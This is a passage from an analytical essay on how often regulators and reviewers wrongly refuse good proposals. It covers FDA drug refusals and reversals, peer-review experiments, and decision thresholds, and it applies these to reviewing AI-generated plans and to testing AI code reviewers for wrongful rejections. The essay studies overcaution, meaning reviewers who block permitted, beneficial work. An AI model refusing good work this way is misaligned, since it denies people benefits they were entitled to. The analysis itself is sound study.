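The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and a mass vaccination against swine flu. None of these overreactions involved someone waiting for permission to do something useful, so the study gives little information about how often approval regimes reject good proposals.

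Its standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer demands such strong evidence that it had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A refusal often stops further testing, so a wrongful rejection is likely to end up among the 32 unsettled cases.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling some highly uncertain risks "real". For example, the study sometimes treated a reported statistical association as proof of cause and effect, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true level of risk. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they doubt this would change the overall result.

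Even if Hansen and Tickner classified every case correctly, a rule against a real danger can still do more harm than good. They put nuclear power among the cases where critics had overlooked other dangers, and genetically modified organisms among the unsettled ones. Neither classification contradicts the estimates for Germany or Golden Rice, because those researchers were asking whether precaution was worth what people gave up for it. The study is good evidence against dismissing warnings as scares, but it does not show that officials responded to them correctly.

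### Does precaution forbid every option?

Cass Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that strong precaution forbids refusals as well as approvals. In energy, it rules out both a nuclear plant, which might melt down, and the coal plant that would replace it, which will pollute the air. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give an answer only because people tend to notice new dangers that they can easily picture and overlook familiar ones.

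John Graham, whom Hansen and Tickner quote, complained that precaution had stopped the United States from building nuclear plants and left it dependent on fossil fuels. He added that people were now citing precaution to justify restricting fossil fuels too.

The philosopher Henk van den Belt makes a similar argument, which Wesseler and Zilberman apply to crops. He compares strong precaution to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should live as if God exists because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. But a jealous Odin might also exist and punish anyone who worships God. Likewise, if the mere possibility that Golden Rice would lead to disaster is enough to forbid it, the mere possibility of disaster without it is enough to require it.

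The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows that people can appeal to caution on both sides of a decision. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, because he thought officials should be careful about injecting foreign material into 200 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after vaccinating 40 million people and receiving reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

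Sunstein's argument works against rules that treat any possible harm as decisive, but it is much weaker against the weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration. That version lets a reviewer compare the dangers on each side and perhaps find an option that reduces both.

American regulators found one in the late 1970s, when scientists discovered that nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. Banning nitrites would have increased the risk of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead, the Department of Agriculture made manufacturers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of beginning monitoring, inspectors found almost no bacon with confirmable levels of the chemicals, and the remaining nitrite still protected people from botulism.

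## How can a refusal be shown to have been wrong?

Doctors keep learning about a drug after a regulator approves it, but a refusal often ends the research that would show whether it was a mistake. As a result, nearly all of a reviewer's known mistakes are wrongful approvals, even if wrongful rejections are more common.

This missing data can make a reviewer too strict even without fear of blame. In the invented example below, a reviewer judges 100 proposals, 60 of them good, and then raises the approval threshold.

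| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved | 45 | 38 |
| Bad proposals approved | 5 | 2 |
| Good proposals refused | 15 | 22 |
| Bad proposals refused | 35 | 38 |
| Errors the reviewer learns about | 5 | 2 |
| All errors | 20 | 24 |

Total errors rise from 20 to 24 under the higher threshold, but the errors the reviewer sees fall from five to two, so the reviewer concludes that the higher threshold works better.

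Researchers can recover some of the missing data. They can look at what happened where another regulator approved the same proposal, or check whether the first regulator later reversed its decision. They can also ask a second group of reviewers to judge the proposal independently, or submit proposals already known to be good and count the refusals.

Whichever method researchers use, they need to ask both whether the drug would have helped patients and whether the reviewer could have known that at the time.

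### Approval in another country

Wardell used this method to compare British and American medicines in the 1970s. A recent candidate is Lytenava, a treatment for wet macular degeneration, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The FDA has refused it three times, but the European Union and Britain have approved it. It went on sale in Germany and Britain in June 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Outlook Therapeutics Stalled*.

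The regulators largely agreed about the drug itself. Eyewire's *FDA Issues Another CRL to Outlook Therapeutics for Wet AMD Drug Candidate* reports that the FDA accepted that one sound trial had shown a benefit. The agency wanted further evidence to confirm the result, but did not specify what kind. The comparison therefore shows that the FDA set a higher threshold, but does not establish that the threshold was too high.

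To find out whether Americans lost anything, researchers would have to follow the European patients and compare them with Americans using other treatments, such as the established drug ranibizumab. They would also have to assume that the patients and their care were otherwise similar. A foreign approval is not enough, because side effects may emerge only after years of use, as they did with the heart drug practolol in Britain. The method also misses any drug that every country refuses or that no company submits.

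### The Replimune dispute

An agency that approves a drug it once refused may seem to be admitting a mistake. The FDA reversed or reopened several refusals in 2026, and the most disputed case was RP1, a melanoma treatment from Replimune. RP1 is a genetically engineered herpes virus that doctors inject into tumours to destroy cancer cells and provoke an immune response. Replimune wanted to sell it for use with nivolumab, an immunotherapy, in patients whose cancer had grown despite drugs of that type.

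The FDA refused RP1 in July 2025 and again on 10 April 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned on 12 May, and by early June the agency had reopened the application. On 30 July its outside advisers voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were meaningful, and on 6 August the FDA approved the drug.

All three applications relied on a single-arm trial, in which every patient receives the treatment and there is no comparison group. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 33.6% of the 140 patients (Doherty, 2026, *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*). Replimune argued that only 5 to 7% would have responded to more immunotherapy of the kind that had already failed them.

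In its second refusal letter, the FDA objected that the trial could not separate the effect of RP1 from that of nivolumab. It also did not trust the comparison with earlier patients, who might have differed in how ill they were or which treatments they had received. In March 2021 the agency had recommended a randomised trial, although it later allowed Replimune to apply without one.

The letter also questioned how the company had counted responses. In 53% of the patients who responded, the trial was tracking only injected tumours, so nobody could tell whether the treatment had worked beyond the injection site. Surgeons had removed tissue from some tumours before doctors measured them. Doctors had also re-injected growing tumours before independent assessors could decide whether the cancer had progressed.

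The FDA's reanalyses produced two lower response rates. The numbers of patients in the next table follow from the published percentages.

| Calculation | Responses | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replimune's | 47 | 140 | 33.6% |
| FDA's, with doubtful responses counted as failures | 22 | 140 | 15.7% |
| FDA's, with only the patients it could evaluate | 22 | 89 | 24.7% |

Both of the FDA's rates appear to count the same 22 responses. Even the lower rate is more than twice the 5 to 7% that Replimune expected without RP1, and its 95% confidence interval starts at 10.1%. The apparent benefit therefore remains after the doubtful responses are discarded. But surgery or re-injection may also have affected some of the 22, and the comparison assumes that the trial's patients resembled earlier ones. Michael Wong, who led the study, told Doherty that the trial's patients were not an unusually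 favourable group, since 66% had cancers that had resisted immunotherapy from the start.

Replimune argued that a comparison group on nivolumab alone would have been unethical, because that type of drug had already failed these patients. This argument is weaker as a reason for having no comparison group at all, because the company's own larger trial randomly assigns patients to RP1 with nivolumab or to another treatment their doctor chooses. By the second refusal, the company could report on only 40 of that trial's planned 400 patients.

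When the FDA announced the approval, it said that one in four patients had responded, for a median of nearly 14 months. These figures are much closer to those in its reviewers' reanalysis than to Replimune's, which were one in three and almost 25 months. The agency seems to have decided that the lower figures were good enough, not that its reviewers had miscalculated.

### What does a reversal prove?

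The reversal on RP1 was one of many. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) counted at least seven therapies that the FDA had approved, revived or reopened between March and early June. Axios' *The FDA's industry-friendly about-face* also names gene therapies for Huntington's disease and Hunter syndrome. A biotechnology lobbyist told Axios that the agency was abandoning an "unhealthy fixation on methodological purity", while an FDA spokesman said the agency's scientific standards had not changed.

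The new decisions could have been better than the old ones, but they could also have other explanations. BioCentury's *Continuing signs of political involvement at FDA* (2026) reports that after Makary left, political appointees met Republican lawmakers and companies pressing for reversals, and that Replimune was among the companies they met. This does not show that lobbying changed the decision, but the reversal could reflect better access to officials rather than better judgement.

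Critics also suspected politics in the refusal. Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, had often intervened in decisions normally left to lower-ranking staff, and he resigned three weeks after the second refusal. *FDA Blocked Melanoma Drug as Confusion Reigned Under Makary* (Allen, 2026) quotes an industry consultant who wondered whether the refusal was Prasad's "last stand". Makary insisted the agency had followed its review teams every time. The letter supports him in this case, because it says a new team and the agency's cancer experts had unanimously found the evidence insufficient.

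The August decision went against the agency's scientists, but its advisers supported it. BioCentury's *FDA regulatory moves reflect a steadying ship* (2026) took the use of a committee as a sign that normal procedure was returning. The advisers' vote is better evidence for RP1 than the change of leadership because they heard both sides in public, although they were judging the same trial.

The FDA has also changed its mind in the other direction. In January 2026 it refused Ebvallo, a treatment for a cancer that can follow a transplant. According to BioWorld, the maker called this "a complete reversal" because the agency had previously confirmed that a single-arm trial would be enough to support an application. With the Huntington's therapy, the FDA first indicated that early trials could support an application, then said they could not, and then reversed itself again. Since the FDA can reverse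 itself repeatedly on the same question, a reversal alone does not show that the earlier decision was wrong.

A reversal is stronger evidence that a refusal was wrong when the new reviewers are better at telling good drugs from bad. Suppose that 40% of refused drugs are good, and that the new reviewers approve half of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones. A drug they approve then has a 57% chance of being good. If they approve half of the bad ones too, the chance stays at 40%, and the reversal is no evidence that the refusal was wrong.

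A larger trial of RP1 will provide a better test. The drug has only accelerated approval, which lets patients use it while its maker finishes that trial. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, reports that results are due in late 2027. If the trial succeeds, it will show that the refusals kept a useful drug from patients for about a year. If it fails, the approval will probably turn out to have been the wrong decision. OncLive's *RP1 Plus Nivolumab Preserves Quality-Adjusted Survival...* (2026) reports that patients spent most of their survival time in good health, but this result comes from the original trial and so has no comparison group either.

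The second refusal might have prevented the larger trial from finishing. Replimune said afterwards that it was laying off more than half its staff, and the oncologist Eric Whitman told Allen that the company might not survive. If it had closed, nobody would have had both the drug and a reason to test it.

Whitman also estimated that RP1 could save as many as 2,500 of the 8,500 Americans expected to die of melanoma in 2026. That is probably far too high, because tumours disappeared completely in only 16.4% of the trial's patients. The same rate would be about 1,400 of the 8,500, and even a complete response is not always a cure. Some of the 8,500 would also have tumours that doctors could not inject.

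### UX111 and the 14-month delay

The case of UX111, a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, is better evidence that a refusal kept a useful treatment from patients. Sanfilippo syndrome type A is an inherited disease that destroys children's brains, and a single infusion of UX111 supplies a working copy of the faulty gene. The FDA refused the therapy in July 2025 because of manufacturing problems and approved it on 17 September 2026.

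Ultragenyx (2025), the company developing UX111, said that the FDA's refusal letter raised no issues with the clinical data and that the agency had called the results for children's development "robust". *Ultragenyx provides additional information regarding its UX111 program for Sanfilippo Type A* (Cure Sanfilippo Foundation, 2025) quotes a company document which adds that the FDA had not finished reviewing those data. The agency had raised no clinical objection, but it had not yet decided that the treatment worked.

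When the FDA approved UX111, it cited a single-arm study in which treated children aged two to five maintained or improved their cognitive abilities, while untreated children in earlier records did worse. This comparison also relies on past patients, but Sanfilippo syndrome follows a fairly predictable decline, so it is easier to tell what would have happened without treatment. The FDA gave UX111 full approval (Walton, 2026, *FDA approves first-ever treatment for Sanfilippo Syndrome Type A, FAYUVI™*), which, unlike RP1's approval, does not depend on a further trial.

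Whether the FDA was right to refuse in 2025 depends on the state of the factories. Ultragenyx said the problems were easy to fix and did not directly concern the product's quality. Global Key Solutions' *FDA CRL*, a summary of the letter, describes the problems as systemic and says the company's corrections were not comprehensive enough. Children continued to receive UX111 in a trial after the refusal, which suggests that the agency did not consider the existing doses dangerous. The agency might have let the company treat more children during the repairs, though a bad batch could do lasting harm because gene therapy is irreversible.

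The available data allow only a rough estimate of the harm from the 14-month delay. Ultragenyx puts the number of patients at 3,000 to 5,000 in the countries where it could sell the treatment, and their median life expectancy at 15 years. If the number of patients is steady, about 200 to 330 turn six each year, or 230 to 390 in 14 months. The company does not say how many live in the United States. If a quarter do, about 60 to 100 American children turned six during the delay and so passed the age range in which the study had measured a benefit.

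Some of those children would have gone undiagnosed or joined the trial, and others may still benefit from later treatment. Younger children also lost something by waiting. If the delay took five years of healthy life from each of the 60 to 100 children, the total loss would be 300 to 500 years. The five-year figure is a guess, because the study measured cognition over a limited period, not survival.

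The FDA was not responsible for all of the delay. Ultragenyx took six and a half months to correct the problems and update its data, and reapplied on 30 January 2026, according to Cure Sanfilippo Foundation's *Ultragenyx resubmits UX111 to FDA for accelerated approval of Sanfilippo Type A* (2026). The agency then took seven and a half months to decide. If the factories were unsafe, the company caused the first part of the delay, and the agency could have shortened only its own review.

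### Publishing the refusal letters

Outsiders can judge a refusal more easily if they can read the reasons for it. For years the FDA published refusal letters only after it had approved the drug, so the public heard about other refusals mainly from the companies. In the summer of 2025 it released about 200 older letters. It then released more from 2024 and 2025 and promised to publish new ones promptly. But BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* found that the agency had blacked out much of the text.

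The RP1 letter shows why publishing refusal letters matters. Replimune had suggested that it and the FDA agreed on the design of its trial. After reading the letter, analysts at BMO Capital Markets concluded that the two had never truly agreed and that the agency's position had been consistent. BioSpace's *Makary defends Replimune melanoma rejection again as FDA tensions build* adds that companies have disclosed more about refusals since the FDA began publishing the letters, presumably because investors can now check what companies say against them.

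The FDA later paused prompt publication of the letters. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that an unnamed drug company had objected in April 2026 that they could reveal commercial secrets. The pause may have ended, because the FDA has since posted a redacted letter dated 9 July 2026. Even if every letter were public, researchers would know only why the agency refused a drug, and would need other evidence to find out whether it worked.

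### A second opinion

An independent second review can test a refusal without waiting for later events, but the reviewers must not know what the others decided. The second FDA team to assess RP1 knew that the first had refused it, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in a blind review.

Companies can also appeal a refusal. Outlook Therapeutics, the maker of Lytenava, appealed to a higher office in the FDA after the drug's third refusal. According to Retinal Physician's *Outlook Wins FDA Appeal for Ophthalmic Bevacizumab*, the company says the office found substantial evidence that the drug works. Appeals can reveal wrongful rejections, but only when a company has the money and patience to pursue them. Companies do not appeal approvals, so appeals cannot show how often the agency is too lenient.

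NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research, has run two large experiments with independent committees. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent the same 166 papers to two committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees choosing the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 39%, so the two committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

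Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and again a second review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

These rates put a lower limit on the number of errors. If each paper either deserved a place or did not, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed. In 2014 that means at least 43 errors in 332 decisions, or 13%. The true rate could be much higher, because both committees may have made the same mistake about other papers. We also cannot tell from disagreement alone how many of the errors were wrongful rejections. Unlike a drug regulator, which has no quota, a conference has limited places and has to turn away some good papers.

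Rejected papers do leave some evidence, because researchers can publish them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence later traced what had happened to the 2014 submissions. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but drug regulators have no comparable measure for most of the drugs they refuse.

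### Submitting proposals already known to be good

The most direct way to measure wrongful rejections is to give reviewers proposals known to be good, without telling them so, and count how many they refuse. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tried something close to this in a study published in 1982. They took 12 articles that leading psychology journals had published, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and sent each article back to the same journal. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

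The experiment is better evidence of inconsistency than of wrongful rejection, because earlier publication does not prove that an article was good. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so if they had originally accepted the nine articles purely by chance, they would be expected to reject about seven of them the second time.

A stronger test needs proposals whose quality is independently known. A drug agency could take a medicine that large trials later showed to save lives, remove its name, and give reviewers only the evidence that existed when its maker first applied. However, experienced reviewers might recognise the medicine, and standards of evidence change. AI systems that review computer code are easier to test, because researchers can give them code already known to work.

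The test proposals also have to be about as difficult to judge as ordinary ones. If they are unusually clear, reviewers will approve nearly all of them and the test will understate how often reviewers refuse good proposals. A small test can also mislead. If a reviewer refuses three good proposals out of 20, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

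## How strict should a reviewer be?

A reviewer who knew both error rates exactly would still have to decide how many good proposals to give up in order to stop one more bad one. That depends on how much benefit the good proposals would bring and how much harm the bad ones would do.

Suppose that a good proposal brings a benefit B and a bad one does harm H, both compared with refusing. If a proposal has a probability p of being good, approving it brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. Refusing it brings neither. Approval is therefore better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

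p > H / (H + B)

The threshold is 50% if the benefit and the harm are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, as it was for the reviewer who feared blame. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a 10% chance of success is enough, and the reviewer should approve many proposals that will probably turn out badly.

Pauker and Kassirer derived an equivalent formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the formula's. One reason may be that patients and doctors do not weigh the harms of treatment and disease equally, so the researchers add a term for the decision-maker's values. The formula also assumes that nobody can get more information before deciding.

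### The best threshold for a drug trial

Whatever the disease, drug regulators usually allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which limit would do patients the least harm.

In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, half the patients in a trial take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either improves the average result by one-eighth of a standard deviation or does nothing except cause side effects, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The regulator approves the drug if the treated patients do better by a large enough margin. They chose that margin and the size of the trial together to minimise the expected harm to everyone with the disease.

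The model includes the harm of approving ineffective drugs, of rejecting effective ones, and of the trial itself. An ineffective drug hurts the patients who test it, and a longer trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. The model assumes that the delay from each extra patient per group does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug outright, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group does 4% as much. Even in the best trial for pancreatic cancer, slightly more than half of the expected harm comes from the trial itself, mostly because of this delay.

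They rated the severity of each disease on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They added the deaths from a disease in the United States in 2010 to the years people lived with it, weighting those years by how disabling it was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as the harm of an ineffective drug, whatever disease the drug was meant to treat.

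| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

In an earlier version of their paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the standard 2.5% significance threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they examined and too lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), gives ranges for the optimal threshold instead: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

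The 27.9% is the share of ineffective drugs that would be approved, which differs from the share of approved drugs that would be ineffective. Out of 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, the regulator would approve about 99 of the effective drugs and 28 of the ineffective ones, so 22% of approved drugs would not work. With a conventional trial that has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, it would approve 90 effective drugs and two or three ineffective ones. The looser rule therefore lets through nine more effective drugs and about 25 more ineffective ones. In the model, this does less harm overall because missing an effective drug does ten times as much harm per patient as approving an ineffective one.

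The threshold formula explains these results. For pancreatic cancer, H is 0.07 and B is 0.71, so the regulator should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 58%.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 50% chance that a drug works is an assumption. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it to 60% would increase the best rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. But if only one drug in ten worked, their formula would give about 9% for a trial of the same size. The standard 2.5% would be right only if about one drug in 50 worked.

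The model also sets the loss from rejecting an effective drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. That is a high estimate for a drug that improves results by an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug would relieve only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best rate for the same trial falls to about 8%. If, in addition, only one drug in ten works, the rate falls to about 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard. The case for a looser threshold in pancreatic cancer therefore holds under either change alone, but not under both.

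Another weakness is that the model takes the supply of drugs as fixed. Suppose that a trial costs a company $100 million and approval is worth $500 million. With a 2.5% chance of approval, testing a useless drug brings in $12.5 million on average, so the company won't test it. With a 27.9% chance, it brings in about $140 million, and the company can profit by testing drugs it expects to fail. As the share of useless candidates grows, the best threshold becomes stricter. Tabarrok would point out that smaller trials would also encourage companies to test promising drugs that they now abandon. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

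The supply of drugs matters a lot here because the trial adds so little value in the model. Approving every pancreatic cancer drug without a trial would cause only about a seventh more expected harm in the model than running the best possible trial. But the share of candidates that work would surely fall below half if companies no longer had to test them.

People also disagree about whose losses to count. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer may accept side effects that a drug company would not, because the company might have to pay for them in court. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate how much harm each kind of error does, while the FDA would still make the decision.

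Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, calculated the best false-positive rate using a survey that asked people with heart failure how much risk of complications or death they would accept from an implanted device in return for a longer or more active life. For a trial with 600 patients per group, the best rate was 3.2%, only slightly looser than the standard 2.5%. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, it could fall below 2.5%. Device makers helped to pay for the study and would gain from a looser standard, which makes the modest result more credible.

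The FDA has begun to consider this approach. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), issued in January, describes 2.5% as the usual limit. For trials that formally combine new results with earlier information, it also allows companies to propose criteria that minimise the expected loss from both kinds of error. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome the draft but acknowledge the concern that companies could choose optimistic starting assumptions. That concern is serious, because raising the starting assumption from 50% to 60% nearly doubles the best rate for pancreatic cancer.

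### A thousand plans

The same reasoning applies to AI-generated plans. Suppose that of 1,000 plans, 900 are good and each bring a benefit of 10, and 100 are bad and each do harm H. Strict review stops 95% of the bad plans and 30% of the good ones. Lenient review stops 80% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones.

| | Strict review | Lenient review |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans blocked | 270 | 45 |
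| Bad plans blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Good plans approved | 630 | 855 |
| Bad plans approved | 5 | 20 |
| Net benefit | 6,300 − 5H | 8,550 − 20H |

Strict review blocks 225 more good plans, losing 2,250 in benefits, and stops 15 more bad ones. It is better only if H, the harm from one bad plan, is greater than 150, which is 15 times the benefit of a good plan.

Reviewers can also approve everything or refuse everything. Approving everything is best if H is below about 5.6, because review of either kind then loses more than it saves. Lenient review is best from there up to 150, and strict review from 150 to 1,260. Above 1,260, the reviewer should refuse every plan, because the five bad plans that get through strict review do more harm than the 630 good ones do good.

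Reviewers who use the threshold formula here should apply it to the plans that strict and lenient review treat differently. If strict review blocks everything that lenient review would, there are 240 such plans, and 225 of them (94%) are good. That is also the percentage the formula requires when H is 150. If a reviewer applied the formula to the average plan when H is 100, they might refuse everything, because the formula requires 91% and only 90% of all plans are good. But the 240 disputed plans meet that threshold, and lenient review gives the best result. All these figures assume that the planner is not trying to mislead the reviewer.

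The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials of a new drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the agency would normally accept one trial with supporting evidence. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency may still ask for two, and that more than half of 2020's 49 new medicines had already reached the market with one trial.

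If a trial passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs and 90% of effective ones, requiring success in two trials lowers those rates to 0.06% and 81%. Dropping the second trial therefore lets through nine more of every 100 effective drugs and 2.4 more of every 100 ineffective ones. If half of all candidates work, dropping it is worthwhile as long as an ineffective drug does less than 3.7 times as much harm as an effective one does good. If only one in ten works, the harm has to be less than 0.4 times the benefit. The calculation leaves out the supporting evidence and the time that a second trial takes, both of which favour the new rule.

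### Delay and further evidence

Strict review usually takes longer, and people lose some benefit while they wait, even from plans that are approved. If the delay reduces the benefit of each approved good plan by 5%, strict review of the 1,000 plans loses another 315 and is better only if H exceeds 171, instead of 150. But blocking a good plan loses less if people can use a substitute. If the substitute would provide half the benefit, blocking a good plan loses only 5, and, leaving delay aside, strict review is better once H exceeds 75.

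A reviewer who is unsure can also look for more evidence. If H were 20, a perfect test of the 240 disputed plans would be worth little. The reviewer should approve all of them without a test, so testing would only prevent the harm from the 15 bad plans, a total of 300, or 1.25 per plan tested. If H were 150 or more, the reviewer would have no reason to approve any of them without a test. Testing would let the reviewer approve the 225 good ones, which are worth 2,250, or 9.4 per plan tested. Real tests are worth less because they make mistakes, and any loss from delay reduces their value further.

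Montazerhodjat and Lo's trials show the same trade-off. Their best trial for prostate cancer has more than twice as many patients as their best trial for pancreatic cancer. Pancreatic cancer patients have more to lose from waiting for extra evidence, and the regulator needs less evidence to approve the drug.

### When harm cannot be undone

The threshold formula treats each decision as final, but a reviewer can often refuse now and approve later. If the harm would be permanent, waiting may be worthwhile even for a proposal that looks good on present evidence. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing natural areas.

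Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 10 in its first year. After that, it has a 60% chance of bringing another 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm of 120, and nobody can restore the valley once it is flooded. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 60 − 48 = 22. If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it loses the first year's benefit, which leaves an expected value of 12. But if ecologists can find out during that year whether the dam would do harm, the government can build the dam if it would be harmless and reject it otherwise. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60.

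The quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives, which here is 60 − 12 = 48. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that this value is always positive in Arrow and Fisher's model but does not always justify waiting. If the dam's first-year benefit were more than 48, the government should build it immediately.

The argument also depends on the information arriving even if the dam isn't built. When people can learn only by going ahead, the case for starting is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They think research can usually answer environmental questions without development. Drugs fall in between, because trials reveal a great deal before approval, but some side effects appear only after years of ordinary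 use, as practolol's did.

A lost benefit can be irreversible too, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the dam's figures described a drug for a fatal disease, and two-thirds of its later benefit would go to patients who will die within the year without it. Waiting would then be worth only 20, so approving the drug at once would be better. A regulator can also withdraw a drug that proves harmful, which prevents further harm but does not help patients already injured.

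Even when harm builds up over time, the prospect of learning more does not always justify caution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should consume less of a product that may turn out to be toxic if they expect to learn more about the danger later. In their two-period model, the product's effects accumulate, as those of carbon dioxide do, and scientists learn more about the danger between the periods.

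Expecting to learn more is a reason to worry less now, because better information will let people deal with the danger more efficiently later, but also a reason to cut back early, because the news may be very bad. Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk, described by a function v that gives the value they place on each level of consumption. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. When the model gives a clear answer, the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if P is greater than 2A.

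This condition is demanding. For a common family of functions, in which A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, it holds only if γ is less than 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100.

Irreversibility is another reason for caution. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, expecting better information cut present consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if nobody could remove the toxic product later. With γ at 2, the effects of information and irreversibility worked in opposite directions, and more information could raise or lower consumption. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich write that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis". A reviewer who wants to wait therefore needs a more specific reason than scientific uncertainty, such as a study due soon that could change the decision.

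### Rare but very large harms

In the example so far, every bad plan does the same amount of harm. In practice a few may do far more than the rest, as Vioxx did among the drugs approved faster in the 1990s. Suppose 99 of the 100 bad plans do harm of 20 each and the last does harm of 100,000. The average harm is then about 1,020, and strict review is much better, although lenient review would be better without that one plan.

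The reviewer usually doesn't know whether such a plan exists. Suppose that ordinary bad plans do harm of 20, so lenient review is ahead by 1,950 per 1,000 plans, and that each plan also has a small chance q of causing a catastrophe that does harm of one million. Strict review stops 95% of the catastrophic plans and lenient review 80%. Strict review is then better if q is above about 1 in 77,000. A reviewer should therefore be strict if they believe that one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, but lenient if they believe that it is one in a million.

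Very large benefits can matter as much as very large harms. A refused plan might have prevented a catastrophe, as a vaccine might in a pandemic. Strict review blocks an extra 25% of good plans but only an extra 15% of bad ones. If plans that would prevent a catastrophe are as common as plans that would cause one, and the reviewer is no better at recognising either kind than other plans, these rare cases favour lenient review. To justify strictness, the reviewer needs a reason to think that catastrophic harms are more likely than equally large benefits, or easier to spot.

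Experience helps little in estimating such small chances. If each plan has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n plans is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for q of about 3/n. A reviewer who has seen 1,000 plans without a catastrophe can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 1 in 330. Showing that it is below 1 in 77,000 would take about 230,000 plans without a catastrophe. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, also points out that for software that reads invoices and bank statements, the upper limit on the risk stays above zero even when a test finds no errors.

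This calculation also assumes that the plans are independent and that future plans will resemble past ones. A hundred plans that share one mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and a new AI system or kind of task may make the old record irrelevant.

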